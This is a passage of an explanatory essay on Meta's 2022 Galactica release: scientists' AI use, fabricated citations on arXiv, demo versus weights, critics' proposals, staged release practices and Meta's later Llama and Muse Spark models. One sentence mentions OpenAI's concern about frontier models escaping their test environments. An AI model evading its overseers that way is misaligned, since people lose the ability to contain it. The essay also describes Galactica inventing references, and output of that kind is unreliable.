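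LeCun was right that language models had not destroyed scientific publishing, but by 2025 they had hurt it. His claim was easier to defend when he posted it, because the steepest rise in Zhao and colleagues' data had begun only weeks earlier, in the middle of 2024. That rise showed no sign of levelling off when the data ended.

### Benefits to scientists

The best evidence on LeCun's side is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. They analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, listed more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and surveyed scientists about their work. The survey covered 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). Nearly half used AI every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week and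 putting most of that time into more research.

The scientists estimated the hours themselves, and Google sells the kind of product the study is about. Even so, so many researchers probably wouldn't use a tool every day if it mostly wasted their time. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for ways to verify AI output. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) pointed out that researchers spend some of the time they save checking the results. Checking is a burden, as critics in 2022 expected, but apparently not a big enough one to stop scientists from using AI.

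OpenAI has found similar demand among ChatGPT users. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing, the tasks Meta built Galactica to help with, accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The scientists followed up on the model's output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request called for more expertise. This looks something like the attentive driver in LeCun's comparison. But the messages can't show how carefully anyone checked the output from the other two-thirds, and people who enrol in a ChatGPT plan for researchers are likely to be keener on AI than their colleagues.

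Both studies measure what scientists gain, while LeCun's claim was about the publication system. A gain for scientists may not help that system, because an author who saves seven hours may use them to write another paper that someone else has to review. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this on arXiv. Before language models spread, senior authors whose papers contained fabricated citations had published 62.1% less than comparable authors, but by 2025 they had largely caught up. The extra papers help their authors' careers, but reviewers and readers have to find the false references in them.

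## What the episode taught about releasing models

Nobody has traced any of those false references to Galactica, although anyone has been able to download its weights since launch day. Meta released a paper, code, weights and a demo, and withdrew only the demo. Each part let people do different things and left Meta with a different amount of control.

### What taking down the demo prevented

The paper let other researchers study the methods and results. The code made the model easy to load, and the weights let people run it and train it further. The largest version needed a powerful server, but an ordinary computer could run the smallest. A downloaded copy comes without the website's filter and on-screen warnings, and Meta cannot recall it.

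The demo required no technical skill or special equipment, so it reached far more people than the rest of the release. It was also the only part Meta could still control after launch, by blocking more queries, changing the warnings or shutting it down.

Meta took down the demo but left the model weights online, where it couldn't control how people used them. This did little to prevent deliberate misuse. Someone who wanted to mass-produce fake papers could use the weights, and Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Taylor for Interconnects, pointed out that people could still set up their own demos. But the withdrawal did protect people who would have typed in a question and believed the answer, which was Pineau's stated reason for it. Few of them would have installed a language model to get the same answer. If Meta had been mainly worried about fraud or propaganda, leaving the weights online would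 have made little sense.

### A research project promoted as a writing tool

In his launch post on Twitter, LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said that users could type in some text and Galactica would "generate a paper". Silicon Republic reported the company's claim that these papers would include relevant references and formulas. A year later, Pineau told VentureBeat that people had suddenly expected to use Galactica "to actually write your papers", and that this was not the intent. But LeCun's post had given them good reason to expect it.

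Pineau was involved in the project, and Taylor and colleagues thanked her in the paper for "leadership support". She described a release in which Meta put the model on the code-sharing site GitHub and a researcher tweeted about it. Her account leaves out the demo, which Meta had encouraged everyone to try, according to MIT Technology Review. She did concede that Meta "probably misjudged" the expectations around Galactica.

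Pineau also said that Galactica was never meant to be a product. But Taylor told Interconnects that the team had "immediate product integrations" in mind and an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor that many scientists use to write papers. Galactica was to be a "co-pilot" in Overleaf that authors could prompt for citations. Perhaps Pineau meant only that Meta had no plans to sell Galactica itself.

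The Overleaf plan would have suited the model better than the website did. An author in Overleaf usually knows the field, has already written the sentence and needs one reference for it. That task is close to what the team had tested. On the website, Meta invited people to request a whole article on a subject they might know nothing about.

Most people heard about Galactica from short posts that left out the team's warnings. A more accurate post would have promised mixed results like those Togelius got when he asked the model about his own work. Such a post would probably have attracted fewer users and less anger.

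### Why the team launched it anyway

In the 2023 statement that Willison reproduced, Taylor blamed the launch on overwork. He also wrote that the team had assumed "good faith" and expected that, with four disclaimers about hallucinations, it could show people the model "warts and all".

In the later interview with Interconnects, Taylor described the launch as more of a gamble, saying, "We probably took a lot more risk than we should have done." Language models were not a priority at Meta, while he guessed that OpenAI had 200 people working on them, and his team wanted to be first. They thought people might not be ready for a demo, particularly one from Meta, but that it would quickly show them what scientists wanted to ask.

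The two accounts are compatible. The team seems to have accepted a risk on purpose and then been too busy to manage it.

Taylor said the team raised the demo's temperature to 0.7 because the text read better that way, although this made the citations less accurate. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a language model picks a less likely next token. Such a token can still be acceptable in ordinary prose, but it can make the title of a particular paper wrong. Since Galactica put special markers around its citations, the software could in principle have used a low temperature between the markers and a higher one everywhere else.

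Taylor now thinks the invented references were largely an implementation problem. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the team's experiments had already produced many fabricated citations for obscure papers.

### What outsiders proposed

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNET that Meta should add filters and that researchers should probe their models for hazards before release. He also pointed out that Meta's AI division had no safety team, unlike DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He worried most about later, more powerful models, whose knowledge of chemistry and virology might help someone make a weapon.

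Red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave before release, would have exposed Galactica's faults quickly, since MetaFilter users found them within minutes. But Taylor said the team already knew what the criticisms would be. More testing might have made the problem harder to ignore, but the team mainly needed someone with the time and authority to delay the launch, and a safety team might have done that.

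Taylor told Interconnects that the demo's word filter caused its own backlash because it blocked words that are offensive only in some contexts. A filter that checked the model's answers as well as the user's words might have avoided some of this, but it would have meant more work for an already overstretched team.

Ng wanted developers to compare benefits and harms carefully before releasing a model. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, he admitted that nobody had a robust framework for doing so. He suggested limited-access trials in which outsiders would test whether the tool was useful and the developers would look for ways to reduce harm.

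This was the most practical of the proposals, because it would also have given Taylor's team what it wanted from the demo. A few hundred scientists asking about their own work would have supplied better questions than a crowd on Twitter, and Taylor would have had no reason to complain about journalists querying the model outside its domain. The drawbacks would have been some delay and a greater chance that another company got there first.

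Omar Sanseviero, a machine learning engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts Galactica's weights, raised the issues of documentation, licensing and channels for reporting faults. Meta could have added a reporting channel with little effort, and some of the people who posted bad answers on Twitter might have used it.

Pineau acknowledged to VentureBeat that Meta had released Galactica without a responsible use guide, "which we've learned to do". Such a guide explains what a model is suitable for and how developers should test anything they build with it. It would have been more useful to people downloading the weights than to visitors to the website, which already had four disclaimers. Pineau also said that today Meta "would just manage the release", which is closer to what Ng had asked for.

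### Release practices before and since

Meta had been more careful six months earlier. In May 2022 it announced OPT-175B, a general-purpose language model about the size of GPT-3. It published smaller versions openly but used a gated release for the largest, in which researchers applied for the weights and Meta decided who got them. Taylor and colleagues presumably knew about this option, since they built on OPT's training software and thanked its developers in their paper, but they published everything so that others could build on their work.

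In June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, published joint recommendations for deploying them. They advised developers to set and enforce rules against misuse, evaluate models for harmful behaviour, document known weaknesses and work with outside experts. Meta was not a co-author. Its team had documented Galactica's weaknesses well and had run standard tests for bias and toxicity, but it had not evaluated the long articles that the demo would write. Some of the recommendations, such as monitoring use, work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, so Meta could have followed those for the demo but not for the weights.

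Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, set out the options more systematically in 2023. Her scale has six levels: fully closed, gradual release, a hosted website, access through a programming interface, downloadable weights, and fully open. Outsiders can study a more open model more thoroughly, but its developer has less power to prevent misuse.

Meta released Galactica's demo website and downloadable weights on the same day, rather than in stages. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing larger and larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse. Meta could have started by opening only the demo to invited scientists, and released the weights last because it could never take them back.

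Some developers now divide the release process into stages that begin before the public sees a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, use by the company's own staff and release to outsiders, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI designed these reviews for far more capable systems, and its main concerns are models that escape their test environments or help people cause serious harm. But a similar review at Meta in 2022 would have required someone to decide whether a base model was ready for the public.

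OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star", so they are still more a goal than a routine. They would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas LeCun, in defending Galactica, mostly expected critics to show that the harm was real.

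### ChatGPT and the charge of a double standard

LeCun has complained that people attacked Galactica and then welcomed ChatGPT, which also made things up. In 2023 he told Forbes that the public had treated ChatGPT like the "second coming of the messiah" (Nolan, *ChatGPT was treated like the 'second coming of the messiah'*).

The press was less forgiving than this suggests. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* collected some of the coverage from the first days after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Marcus asked how the system could seem brilliant one minute and "breathtakingly dumb" the next. Mashable called it "amazing, creative, and totally wrong", and The Atlantic recommended treating it as a toy. By 5 December, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had banned ChatGPT's answers because so many were wrong. OpenAI kept ChatGPT online throughout, and within two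 months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

ChatGPT also differed from Galactica in that OpenAI had trained it further using human feedback. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts, and the training rewarded the kind of answer they preferred. Even after this training, ChatGPT still invented facts and references.

OpenAI also promised less than Meta had. It introduced ChatGPT as a model for conversation and warned in the announcement that answers could sound plausible but be wrong, a problem it called "challenging" to fix. A user who wanted a poem or a polite email could be happy with ChatGPT even if it was unreliable on facts. Meta had offered Galactica for science, where a false reference defeats the purpose. Galactica could also write a poem, but Lambert recalled that it did so only if the user formatted the request like a document heading.

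Taylor believes the chat format was a big part of ChatGPT's success. The format may also have made errors easier to forgive, because a reader can question a reply in a conversation, while an article with a reference list looks finished.

Who released a model also mattered. Ng attributed part of the hostility to Galactica to distrust of Meta, whose social networks had contributed to polarization and the spread of disinformation. He noted that Stability AI, a much lesser-known company, had faced little criticism for releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards. Ng thought it reasonable to hold a big company to a higher standard because of its track record and its ability to push a new product to far more people. Taylor told Interconnects that he was not sure human-feedback training would have saved Galactica, given that people still associated Meta with the 2016 US election.

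In August 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that told users Donald Trump was still president (The New York Times, 2023). Carpenter (2023) described a barrage of bad press over the chatbot in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative.’* Galactica was the second Meta language model in four months to make headlines for writing nonsense.

LeCun is right that Meta got a rougher reception than a less distrusted company would have. But that doesn't establish a double standard, because Galactica and ChatGPT also differed in their training, their format and what their makers promised. Nobody can say how much each difference affected the reception. LeCun gave a partial explanation himself in January 2023, when he called ChatGPT "nothing revolutionary" but "well put together", as Carpenter reported. Meta had released Galactica without the extra work that went into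 ChatGPT.

### Meta's later models

Meta's next major language model, LLaMA, came out on 24 February 2023 as a gated release. When someone asked LeCun why researchers had to fill in a form, he answered that the last time Meta made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face". His answer, quoted by VentureBeat, is the clearest evidence that Galactica's reception changed how Meta released a model.

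Galactica was probably not the only reason Meta restricted access to LLaMA. Meta had used a request form for OPT-175B before Galactica, so LLaMA was partly a return to an earlier practice. The New York Times, citing people familiar with the discussions, also reported that Meta's legal and policy teams had resisted releasing LLaMA openly. They reminded Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on the company's platforms. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned that open release could attract regulators' attention, but Zuckerberg wanted to release something fast because of ChatGPT.

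Meta gave LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests. About a week after the release, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. A gated release of weights depends on every recipient keeping them private, which was unlikely with 4,000 recipients. In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Zuckerberg about LLaMA, calling Meta's approach risky and comparing it unfavourably with ChatGPT.

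Meta responded to the demand for LLaMA by becoming more open. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially for free. This time Meta included a responsible use guide and a version it had trained further for conversation and red-teamed. Pineau told VentureBeat that the lessons of Galactica had been "folded into our next generation of models". The guide was the only change she specifically attributed to Galactica, and by then ChatGPT had given every developer reasons to train and test models more thoroughly.

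Meta had trouble with promotion again in April 2025, when it released Llama 4. It advertised excellent benchmark scores, but had obtained some of them with specially tuned models that differed from the ones it released to the public. *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026) reports that LeCun later admitted the results "were fudged a little bit". Galactica's launch posts had oversold what the model could do for a user, but its benchmark results were sound, unlike the misleading ones for Llama 4.

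Meta's next release, Muse Spark, came a year later, on 8 April 2026. People can use it free on Meta's website and app, but Meta has not released the weights or disclosed the model's size, design or training data, as *Life After Llama* reported. Meta published a 158-page safety report the following week, so people could use the model before they could read the full account of its risks. By contrast, Meta had published Galactica's paper on the same day as the model.

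Neither Williams nor *Life After Llama* connects the closed release to Galactica. By then, Meta had spent billions of dollars on a new AI team and was preparing to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers, so it had a commercial reason to stop giving away its best model.
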